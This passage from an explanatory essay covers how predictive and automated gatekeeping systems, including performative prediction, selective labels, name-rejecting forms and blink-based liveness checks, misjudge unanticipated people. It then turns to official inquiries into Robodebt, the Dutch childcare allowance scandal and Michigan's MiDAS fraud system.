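The stable model's predictions come true. The lowest-risk model's predictions are off by five percentage points for each group, but its average error is still smaller than the stable model's because it widens the gap between the groups' repayment rates, which makes individual repayments easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively optimal, but it is optimal only by the bank's measure of error. Members of group B repay less often under the stable model than if the bank had treated everyone alike, and even less often under the optimal one.

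Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions influence people only weakly and the loss function is well behaved. In that case, the bank can reasonably retrain its model instead of searching for the optimal one. The search is usually much harder because the bank can observe a model's effect only by using it.

### Accurate predictions that are no use

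Long before machine learning, economists argued about whether public predictions could come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can change what people do and still come true.

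A published election forecast can be correct even if it changes how people vote, as a square graph can show. The horizontal axis gives the share of the vote that a pollster predicts for a candidate, and the vertical axis gives the share the candidate then receives. If the result varies smoothly with the prediction, its line runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge and must meet the diagonal, where prediction and result are equal. A pollster who published the figure at that point would be right. The argument fails if the line jumps, as it can at a threshold, and it doesn't provide a way to find the crossing.

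In 2025, Perdomo addressed both problems by proving that an institution can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however its predictions influence outcomes, provided the outcomes lie within a fixed range. Accurate here means calibrated, so that among people given a 70% chance, about 70% succeed, both overall and within each group on a list the institution draws up. An algorithm predicts one case at a time, observes the outcome and adjusts, so that its errors cancel out over time. Known algorithms can do this even against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. The institution keeps every version of the model the algorithm produced and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the number of cases the algorithm has processed.

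The proof covers predictions that change outcomes, as when a high interest rate causes a default, but not applicants who change the details they submit. The institution also has to observe what happened to everyone it made predictions about, which a gatekeeper that turns people away cannot do. The list of groups can be very long, but it offers no specific protection to a group that nobody thought to describe.

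Perdomo also gives an example in which calibrated predictions are worthless. The model has the same information about everyone. People succeed one percentage point more often than predicted if the prediction is 50% or lower, and one point less often if it is higher, so no single prediction is exactly right. A model that picks at random between 50% and a tiny fraction more is right on average, because people succeed 51% of the time after the first prediction and about 49% after the second. But its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example.

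Predicting 0% for everyone would reduce the error to 0.01, because only 1% of people would then succeed. Predicting 100% would give the same error, but 99% would succeed. The two policies score equally well on predictive accuracy. An institution that prefers one must include people's outcomes in its objective, and Perdomo notes that a loss function can do this.

### Applicants who change what they show

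In theories of strategic classification, the institution publishes a rule and applicants then adjust their details to suit it. Someone whose true details are *x* chooses new details *x′* to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f is the benefit of the decision those details earn and c is the cost of changing them. If passing the employer's filter is worth €500 to the payroll clerk, and entering her six winters as one unbroken job carries a risk that she values at €200, the theory predicts that she will do it. If better checks raised that cost to €600, she would stay honest and the filter would refuse her. The theory also covers changes that are real improvements, such as taking a course, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn against assuming that all adaptation is cheating.

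An employer who expects applicants to pad their scores can raise the cut-off to compensate. Suppose the employer wants everyone whose true score is at least 50, and any applicant can add up to 10 points and would find it worthwhile. The employer raises the cut-off from 50 to 60. An applicant with a true score of 52 adds eight points and gets in, while one with 48 can't reach 60. The decisions are exactly what the employer wanted, as long as everybody pads. Someone with a true score of 55 who doesn't know that padding is normal, or won't do it, gets a false refusal.

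Researchers use the term "social burden" for the effort or expense qualified people need to be accepted. Standard theory assumes that applicants are fully informed and all respond strategically in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, these lead to the optimal rules with the greatest social burden. The standard theory also predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often don't occur in practice, and its stable points disappear if even a small share of applicants don't respond strategically. Models in which people respond imperfectly produce less harsh rules.

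For an unanticipated case, the distance to the cut-off matters most. The payroll clerk would have to raise her score from 0.35 to 0.5, while an equally good clerk with a conventional career might already be above the cut-off and not need to change anything. Under this theory, the qualified people whom the model underrates most have to do the most to adapt.

### The power to steer people

An institution can lower its performative risk by fitting its model better to people as they are, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how far a firm can do the second. They define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by choosing among the rules open to it:

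P = the maximum over rules f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be under rule f, and dist is the investigator's chosen measure of difference. Suppose the marketplace at its stable point could set its expectation anywhere from 0 to 20. Choosing 0 would change messages the most, cutting every seller's by 10, so the marketplace's performative power is 10 messages per seller.

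Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's performative power limits what it can gain by steering people's behaviour. A firm with no performative power can do no better than fit its model to current data. In their model of strategic applicants, a monopoly has the most power, because people will accept any burden up to the value of the service to qualify. Competition reduces this power. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero, because applicants can get the same service without meeting a demanding rule.

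A welfare agency is in the monopolist's position, because claimants can't get the benefit elsewhere. Employers compete for staff, but the result about competition assumes that a refused applicant can find an employer with a different rule. That may not be true if many employers buy the same screening software. Researchers would need hiring records to check whether the same people are refused everywhere.

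Investigators can estimate a lower limit on a firm's performative power without modelling the whole market, by measuring the effect of one change the firm could make. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment in which consistently moving the top search result down the page reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. Combining a cautious version of that figure with assumed market shares, they calculate that Google could influence about 30% of visits to a rival price-comparison site. Performative power includes change of any kind, so a high figure doesn't establish that people are worse off.

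### Refusals that leave no evidence

The marketplace could count every seller's messages, but a lender with selective labels has no such record for the people it refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the institution wants to know P(Y | X), the chance of success Y for someone with details X. Its data instead give P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of success for someone with those details whom an earlier decision-maker chose to admit.

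Suppose a new kind of applicant appears, 70% of whom would succeed. The institution admits the first ten and, by bad luck, only four succeed. It now estimates their success rate at 40%, which is below its 50% threshold, so it stops admitting them. It then sees no more outcomes, so the estimate stays at 40% permanently.

About one in 21 groups with a true success rate of 70% would have four or fewer successes in their first ten cases. If the institution instead applied its threshold after every applicant, starting with the first, it would eventually shut out about 43% of such groups, most of them after a handful of cases. The opposite error tends to correct itself. If only 30% of a group would succeed but six of the first ten do, the institution keeps admitting its members and soon sees most of them fail.

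The remedy in this example is a trial. If the institution admits another 50 people, about 35 will succeed. Together with the first ten, that makes 39 successes in 60, or 65%, which puts the group back above the threshold. But the institution has little reason to expect this, because it believes the success rate is 40%. If each success earns it €500 and each failure costs it €500, it expects 20 successes and 30 failures, a loss of €5,000. The trial would actually bring in about €10,000.

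*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for an institution in this position that cares only about its own returns. The model has one kind of applicant with an unknown success rate. Early on, the institution should admit applicants even if their estimated success rate is somewhat below its normal threshold, because each admission also provides information. It should become stricter as results accumulate. If it values present returns more than future ones, it may reach a point where it should stop admitting the group for good, after which its estimate no longer changes. If it instead maximises its average return over an unlimited future, it should always keep admitting some applicants.

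An institution can therefore exclude a good group permanently without prejudice or miscalculation. Wei assigns zero loss to a refusal because nobody observes what the refused person would have achieved. This leaves out the applicant's own loss, and including it would strengthen the case for continuing to admit people.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) extends the problem to applicants whose details differ. They prove that if a fixed cut-off excludes a group that would have met it, a new rule trained on the admitted cases can look as good as any other on the available data and still exclude that group. They recommend rules that give every kind of applicant some chance of admission, so that the institution keeps learning. The drawback is that luck partly decides whether some applicants get in.

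Filling in the missing outcomes is cheaper than a trial but riskier. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a method that uses predicted outcomes for refused applicants, and acknowledges that such predictions can amplify bias. In the example, an institution that refused 1,000 people and filled in their outcomes at its estimated rate would record 400 successes and 600 failures. Its estimate would still be 40%, but would now appear to rest on 1,010 cases. The same outcomes are missing when the institution tests a replacement system, because the test data come from the system it hopes to improve, as D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

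Even a trial works only if the institution can tell that the 50 people belong to one group, and in many unanticipated cases it can't. If its data has no column for seasonal work with the same employer, it may admit some returning seasonal workers at random and see them do well, but it will average their results with those of everyone else who has short jobs and long gaps. That average may stay below the threshold.

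### Unknown sizes and older ideas

All these results take the strength of people's responses as given. In the marketplace example, the extra half message that sellers send for each expected message is an invented figure. If it were only 0.005, retraining would settle at about 10.05 and the effect would be too small to matter. Estimating the real figure takes experiments or careful comparisons, and a later section covers measured changes in behaviour. The basic theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, but real applicants remember earlier rules, pass on advice and live through recessions.

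Sociologists described much of this without the mathematics. Robert K. Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. Michel Callon later argued that economic theories help to create the markets they describe, and Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo showed how an options-pricing formula shaped traders' behaviour in ways that made the formula more accurate. MacKenzie distinguished three kinds of model: those that people merely use, those that change behaviour, and those that make the world resemble them. The marketplace's prediction of 20 is of the third kind.

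In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on this tradition and on fifteen years of applied work in government to criticise the mathematical approach. They argue that performativity is a basic condition of using predictions to make decisions, and that the mathematical approach mistakes it for a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium. For instance, when a prosecutor's office uses scores to prioritise cases, the scores affect which witnesses its staff interview and so which cases become strong. They want institutions to keep monitoring and revising such systems, and to judge them by comparing their effects with those of existing practice.

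The criticism is fair to work that treats a stable model as the goal, but less fair to the theory as a whole, since in Perdomo's own example a calibrated, stable predictor is the worst available. Continued monitoring would not be enough either for the new applicants with the 40% estimate, because an institution that admits none of them has no new outcomes to monitor.

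## Case reports of forms and identity checks with no place for some people

People whom a gatekeeper refuses do not appear in its outcome data, but some complain in public, and journalists, programmers and courts record what happened to them. These case reports often show the exact step at which a system failed, which an error rate cannot. The mistaken assumption may be in an input check, which tests an entry before accepting it, in a database column, which limits what the institution can store, or in another system that receives the record later. Each requires a different repair, though the refused person may not be able to tell which one caused the refusal.

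### Names

A contributor to the blog Neatorama (2015) recalls a library whose software required surnames to have at least three letters, so it rejected two-letter Vietnamese surnames. The input check enforced this minimum, and a programmer could have removed it in minutes if nothing else in the system relied on it.

Some websites reject the surname Null because programmers use "null" to mark a missing value, and badly written software confuses the word with the marker. Christopher Null, an American technology journalist, found that most websites accept his name but some send him back to the form with a message that the surname can't be blank, according to the International Business Times UK. He usually gets past this check by typing "Null." with a full stop. Sometimes he combines his middle name with his surname instead, but this fails on sites that refuse surnames of more than one word.

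A form can also accept the surname "Null" without the database storing it. In *Null as a Last Name* (2019), a discussion among users of Adobe's marketing software Marketo, one user reported that the system registered that someone had entered "Null" as a surname but stored no value, so it could not save a customer called John Null. The form had accepted his entry, so he would have had nothing to correct. A reply warned that if an extra character were added to the name, later searches for the real name would not match it.

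In *Null as field value*, Yaron Meiner (2020) described a failure that occurred after a form had accepted an entry. Somebody had typed "null" as a company name, and Marketo left the field empty. The sales database required a company name, so the record never reached it. The entry may well have been junk, which required fields are meant to catch. Meiner could have made the form reject the word, but that would have turned away any company really called Null.

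These failures matter most where institutions check names most carefully. Jennifer Null, of Virginia, had trouble buying plane tickets, opening a utility account and submitting tax information. *When You're Cursed With a Name That Computers Can't Handle*, a Fox News article, quotes the BBC as saying that more important services generally have stricter controls on names. Nontra Null, a clothing designer in California, nearly missed a friend's wedding in India in 2014 because the consulate's systems had trouble processing her surname. TechSpot reports that she now uses her maiden name or adds a hyphen.

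The web design magazine A List Apart criticises forms that refuse names with hyphens, spaces or accents, and points out that Hispanic Americans, many of whom have such surnames, made up 17% of the US population. That group is too large to be a rare exception. The programmer Patrick McKenzie, whose surname is too long for the Japanese income tax system, told the BBC that developers "don't necessarily test for the edge cases" (quoted in Slashdot's *Names That Break Computers*).

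Workarounds also leave false records, which can later make an honest person look dishonest. Suppose a woman lives on a boat and moves between moorings. Her bank's form requires a postcode, so she gives her sister's. Months later, the bank's fraud filter compares that address with the one on her other records, finds a mismatch and raises her risk score. Someone with only one name who types it twice to fill a required surname field could have the same problem when the bank compares the form with a passport.

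### Faces

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. The bank's digital identity check required her to blink, which her injuries prevented. NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC* reports that staff insisted on the blink even though she had come to the branch in person. Staff either lacked the authority to accept her presence as proof or believed they lacked it.

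Asking a customer to blink is a form of liveness detection, which checks that a living person is in front of the camera. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, explains that a bank needs such a check when it opens accounts remotely because a thief could hold up a photograph, wear a mask or play a faked video. Liveness detection is separate from face matching, which compares the customer with the picture on an identity document. Better matching would not have helped Prasun, because the liveness check assumed that every living customer can blink and never accepted her as live. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, writes that the designers of India's identity procedures had not taken disabled users into account, so hers was an unanticipated case in the sense used here.

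Phone makers have found it easier to relax such requirements. Apple lets people set up Face ID without moving their heads and switch off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open. Che notes that the second option removes a safeguard. A phone's owner can reasonably accept that risk because the phone and its contents are theirs. A bank can't let every applicant switch off its liveness check, because impostors would switch it off too. It needs another way to establish that the person is present, such as a video call or a check by a member of staff.

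Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024), a survey by an organisation that campaigns for people with facial differences, describes what happens to people when these checks fail. One respondent was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office disabled face recognition. Another could use banking apps that relied on the phone's own face check, but could not make transfers with one bank because it required a separate registration, which failed. A job applicant could not complete a criminal-record check because identity apps did not accept the applicant's face as real. Someone who tried to register with an online medical service found no human to help, sent a support request and gave up. Officers are nearby at passport gates, but one respondent dreaded them because they usually commented on the respondent's face.

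In Face Equality International's survey of people with facial differences, 12% of respondents who had tried passport gates said the gates had never worked for them, and only 27% said they always did. These figures do not show how often the gates fail people with facial differences. The survey had 60 respondents and no comparison group of people without facial differences. The organisation and its allies recruited respondents largely through social media, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. The organisation does not claim that the results are representative.

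Manufacturers' tests don't supply the missing number either. Che reports that a liveness product from the company iProov was certified in 2024 with a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14%. The certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences, and a low overall rate can hide a much higher one for a small group, as it did for the bank's unusual payers. *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a commentary on websites that estimate visitors' ages from their faces, criticizes a similar gap in the evidence for disabled people.

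Some failures of this kind are anticipated. Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system* reports that the UK government had evidence that its automatic check of passport photographs worked less well for people with some skin colours, but introduced it anyway because officials judged its overall performance sufficient. After the publicity Prasun's case received, an Indian bank that installs a blink test with no alternative can't plausibly claim that nobody had thought of customers like her.

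### The box marked "other"

Many forms offer "other" to people who fit none of the listed answers. Bowker and Star (1999) call this a residual category in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems. They write that an ideal classification would sort by consistent principles, put each thing in exactly one category and cover everything. They found no working system that did all this and doubt that one could exist, so residual categories are a normal part of any scheme.

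An "other" box keeps a form from refusing someone, but it records very little about the person. If the payroll clerk from the earlier sections could tick "other" as her pattern of work, the form would accept her application, but the employer's classifier would then group her with freelancers, people on long sick leave and anyone else who had ticked the same box.

Designers can limit the information lost to an "other" category by choosing where to put it. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death, has "not elsewhere classified" entries throughout but none at the top level. A doctor who can't identify an unusual heart disease can still record that it was a heart disease. Bowker and Star explain that this spreads the uncertainty across the scheme instead of concentrating it in one disease or place.

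Adding a category for every case isn't practical. A 1927 manual for recording joint causes of death listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations on a certificate. Complete instructions would have filled 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each. Doctors already found the certificates tedious, and studies repeatedly found that they favoured certain categories, so a longer list can produce worse records. Bowker and Star add that institutions sometimes know about an anomaly but leave it out because recording it would be too expensive or too politically difficult.

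A badly fitting category does more harm when more of a person's life depends on it. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on a person whose life conflicts with their official classification. Their most extreme case is South Africa under apartheid, where the state assigned everyone to one of four racial groups and used the assignment to decide where people could live, work and go to school. More than 100,000 people formally appealed against their classification, and officials denied most of the appeals. The government's policy was to separate the races, so the scheme's lack of a place for mixed families was not an oversight. Most of these people were harmed by a policy that worked as the government intended.

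### How a category locks in

A category that is easy to change on its first day can become very hard to change later. For example, a hospital might set up a patient database whose sex column holds one letter, M or F. This suits nearly all the patients the designers have in mind.

The hospital's laboratory copies the sex column because the normal ranges for some blood tests differ between men and women. An insurer copies it too and programs its system to reject claims for pregnancy care from anyone marked M. The health ministry starts publishing yearly figures by sex. Parliament then passes a law requiring hospitals to report every patient under one of the two headings.

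A patient whose passport is marked X asks the hospital to record that. Adding X to the form takes an afternoon. But the laboratory has no normal range for X, the insurer's system rejects the record, and the ministry's totals for M and F no longer add up to the number of patients. The hospital could convert X back to M or F whenever it sends a record elsewhere. The other systems would then keep working, but they would still misclassify the patient, and the error would be harder to see. A pregnant transgender man has a different problem. M is the correct entry for him, and the insurer refuses his claim because of it.

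The alternative is for every organisation to change at once. If 12 organisations use the column and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready on the chosen day, there is only about a 54% chance that they all will be. This is category lock-in, sometimes called ontology lock-in, in which a classification has become hard to change because databases, procedures and other systems depend on it.

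Each organisation in this example had a sensible reason to copy the column, and nobody intended to make it permanent. Bowker and Star describe this process as the inertia of an installed base, in which each new system inherits the constraints of earlier ones. People also grow so used to a category that they forget somebody chose it. Depending on shared categories does have benefits, since a hospital can send records to a laboratory without explaining them and researchers can compare one year with another.

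### Two schemes that changed

In October 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its routine data collection. People who identified as multiracial had marched on Washington with their families for the change. Many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared it would blur distinctions that policy relied on. Bowker and Star conservatively estimated the cost of the change at several million dollars. The census adopted the option in 2000.

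Even if the true cost was ten times as high, it was well under a dollar per person in the country. The harder problem was that multiracial people wanted the statistics to describe them accurately, while civil rights groups needed figures they could compare with earlier ones to prove discrimination. The change improved the description but made some of those comparisons more difficult.

India changed its blink test just over two years after Prasun's visit to the bank. She and other acid attack survivors went to the Supreme Court of India, which ruled in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025). The court heard their case together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is blind, and issued 20 directions, according to Moneylife's *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired*. The central bank amended its rules in August 2025, and by January 2026 the National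 Housing Bank was telling housing finance companies to comply.

Databases can't explain that delay, because no other system needed a record of whether a customer had blinked. Che writes that a working alternative had existed for years before the case reached court. The petitioners instead blamed the phrase "live photograph" in the central bank's 2016 rules. According to the extract in Supreme Court Cases, an Indian law reporter, they asked the authorities to accept other facial movements or a voice as proof of life. Banks may have feared that accepting other proof on their own initiative would break the rules. The obstacle was a legal text that every bank had to follow and that one regulator could amend.

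The Reserve Bank of India's amended rules require that a liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". They specify the result and let each bank choose the method, much like the legal standards of "reasonable care" that Hart described. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) also forbids banks to reject an application "without application of mind" and requires an officer to record the reasons. These records could help distinguish an unanticipated case from a strict policy or a data error, if officers write more than a code. But the wording of the rules doesn't show what customers will find when they next open the app, which is what Che asks.

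### People who change with their category

None of the people in these cases changed to match the category that fitted them badly, but people sometimes do. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect in *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006). People react to being classified, their reactions change them, and experts then revise the classification.

Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows spread the idea. Within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities, and therapists came to expect such numbers. Hacking's point is that some people experienced themselves in this way in 1985, though people in 1955 did not. He thinks one can accept this without deciding whether the disorder was real.

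Looping differs from the strategic behaviour in the mathematical models, where applicants alter what they submit to get a better decision. Nontra Null's hyphen is strategic in that sense and doesn't change how she sees herself. Bowker and Star give an example closer to looping. They imagine an Anglo-Australian whose official documents force a choice between the two identities, and whose friends find one label more convenient. Such a person may gradually become more Australian. An auditor would then find the records accurate, for much the same reason the marketplace's prediction of 20 messages looked accurate.

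Bureaucracies can produce looping without intending it. Hacking notes that schools in rich countries use official criteria to identify children who need special help, and those criteria then shape what it means to be autistic. He stresses that this isn't necessarily bad, since the children receive services. People can also take control of a category, as gay people did after doctors treated homosexuality as an illness.

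Philosophers dispute how much classifying people changes them. Tsou (2025) critically examines Hacking's claim that looping makes the people in a category inherently unstable, or "moving targets". Hacking's best cases come from psychiatry, where patients may spend years with experts who believe in the diagnosis. A web form that someone fills in once a year probably has a much weaker effect, unless schools, employers and welfare offices all use the same category.

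### Columns, models and instructions

An assumption built into a database column is usually the easiest kind to find. An engineer can enter a two-letter surname, see the rejection, trace it to a line of code, and repeat the test to check the repair. Most of the work is in fixing the other systems that have copied the column.

A trained model contains no such line. To fix a liveness model trained on faces that blink normally, a bank has to collect images of people whose faces don't, retrain the model, and check that it still rejects photographs and masks. A model retrained on current customers may still fail new ones, because facial differences vary widely. The 60 people in the Face Equality International survey listed more than ten kinds, from birthmarks to paralysis, and one person's phone had trouble recognizing them at different stages of healing.

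With a language-model reviewer, the bank can edit the policy, and the new wording applies from the next case. It could copy in the Indian central bank's sentence about people with special needs, which a blink detector couldn't process. A capable reviewer might infer that a customer who can't blink could turn her head or speak instead. The bank would still need to rerun old cases, because a sentence added for one group can change decisions about others, including impostors who say they can't blink.

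The reviewer also has to pass its decision to the same databases as before. It may correctly treat Null as a surname and approve John Null's application, but a database that treats his name as a missing value will still lose the application. He will have been told he was accepted, and neither he nor the bank will have an obvious reason to look for the fault.

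## Official inquiries into welfare eligibility and fraud screening

Pragya Prasun could describe what the bank's blink test required her to do, but not who had chosen the test or what they knew at the time. Official inquiries can often find this out, because their members can demand internal documents and question ministers and officials under oath. Governments and parliaments usually hold inquiries only after large failures, so the findings are useful for understanding how automated gatekeepers go wrong but are poor evidence of how often they do.

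In three well-documented failures, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan demanded that people repay welfare money. Such a demand can amount to a late false refusal, in which the agency decides, sometimes years later, that an honest person never qualified.

### A year's income divided by 26

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt-recovery programme that became known as Robodebt. By law, each fortnight's benefit depended on what the person had earned in that fortnight. The department compared people's fortnightly declarations with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered. If the result exceeded what a person had declared,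 the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and demanded repayment unless they could show otherwise.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit from January to June and truthfully declares no income. The system divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It therefore counts A$13,000 as undeclared income.

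A simplified benefit can illustrate the resulting debt. Suppose it pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$500. On the averaged income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The department added a 10% penalty to such debts, which brings the demand to A$6,435. She had received A$6,500 in benefit and was entitled to all of it. Averaging also understates her income in the months she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so that error doesn't reduce the debt.

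Deanna Amato had almost exactly this history. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. Her court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

The rule treated claimants as if they earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford analysed official data for the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt, and he reports in an article on Austaxpolicy that few benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year. The share ranged from less than 3% of those on youth payments to between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments.

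A human check can stop a wrong inference from becoming a wrong debt. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, describes how the department shifted that work to recipients. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

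Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people got in touch, and the system averaged the income of those who didn't. Even people who replied could receive an averaged debt. The letter asked them to confirm the total their employer had reported, and those who confirmed a correct total could then receive the debt without warning. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those subject to the online system.

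In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach said the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money. The settlement has a category for those whose debts, once officials recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the sum the government had recovered. The number of people who owed nothing is therefore smaller than 433,000.

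The press was widely reporting wrong debts by December 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled that investigation. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department kept using it. The department stopped only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law.

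The government cancelled the debts based on income averaging, repaid what it had collected and settled a class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. Documents from the royal commission then supported allegations that officials had known the programme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and claimants used them to reopen the case. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to pay the last individually assessed claims by July 2028.

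The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials, Wilson and Mark Withnell, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions are not admissible in a criminal court. It found no corrupt conduct by four others, including the former minister Scott Morrison.

Changes to the law on automated decisions have been slower. In two of its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) urged the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with algorithms open to expert scrutiny and a clear path to review, and a body to audit those decisions. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. An independent MP has introduced a bill to enact both recommendations, according to The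 Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. In September the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own version.

### The whole allowance for one mistake

The Netherlands pays parents an allowance towards childcare fees and expects them to pay part of the fees themselves. Under the tax administration's "all or nothing" approach, a parent who received €10,000 but paid only €1,900 of a required €2,000 contribution would lose her entitlement for the year and have to repay the entire €10,000. A proportionate rule would take back a small part of the allowance.

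Dutch officials refused a personal repayment plan to parents who they thought had probably acted with malice or gross negligence. These parents had to repay in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month for a debt of €10,000, or risk the seizure of their car and the forced sale of their home. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, concluded that the accusations against parents were mostly wrong.

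This approach assumed that an honest parent's records would contain no errors. But parents depended on childcare providers for contracts and timesheets, and according to a government project proposal, these documents contained inaccuracies at most childminder centres. Some providers advertised free childcare, and their customers didn't know the rules forbade it.

When Dutch officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they stopped its customers' allowance, sometimes without warning, before investigating any individual parent. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang claimed benefits from fake addresses, the administration also began to check more applications before paying. A risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications selected suspicious ones for staff to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority later found the model's use discriminatory because one of its several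 dozen indicators drew on applicants' nationality.

The risk model can't explain all of the harm, because parents at one childcare organisation, De Appelbloesem, were already facing large repayments in early 2013, before the new checks began. The committee's remit did not cover risk profiles that included nationality, so its findings do not show how much harm came from the model and how much from the repayment rule.

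Civil servants wrote in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the responsible minister thought it was an isolated case. Judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ended it. The committee found that the courts had for years enforced the legislation more harshly than its text required. A second parliamentary inquiry held 40 hearings and concluded in 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all been "blind to people and law" (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, 2024).

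Nobody has established how many parents the administration wronged. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) puts the number wrongly accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, 69,577 people had applied by the end of 2025 and officials had recognised 43,753 as victims. A quick first check missed about 14,740 parents, whom officials recognised only after a fuller assessment that allowed more time for the records and the parent's own account.

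Officials may also have made the opposite error. The newspaper NRC found from internal emails and seven sources that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If that is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. Each recognised parent is due at least €30,000, and the state had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, ministers told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. After refusing too many people over small errors, the state seems to have set a low bar for compensation, which inevitably meant paying some people it had not harmed.

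### Silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency was short of money when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and employers' records. In some cases it spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's pay. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within ten days, it entered a finding of fraud.

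The procedure depended on honest people seeing the questionnaire and answering it. But the agency also used MiDAS to re-examine claims from as far back as 2007, and people who had found work years earlier had little reason to keep checking an old benefits account.

Michigan made about 50,000 fraud findings against unemployed people between October 2013 and August 2015, some with human review and some without. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state later acknowledged that 93% of the findings no human had reviewed were wrong. It had confirmed more than 20,000 of the 50,000 as false while it was still checking the rest.

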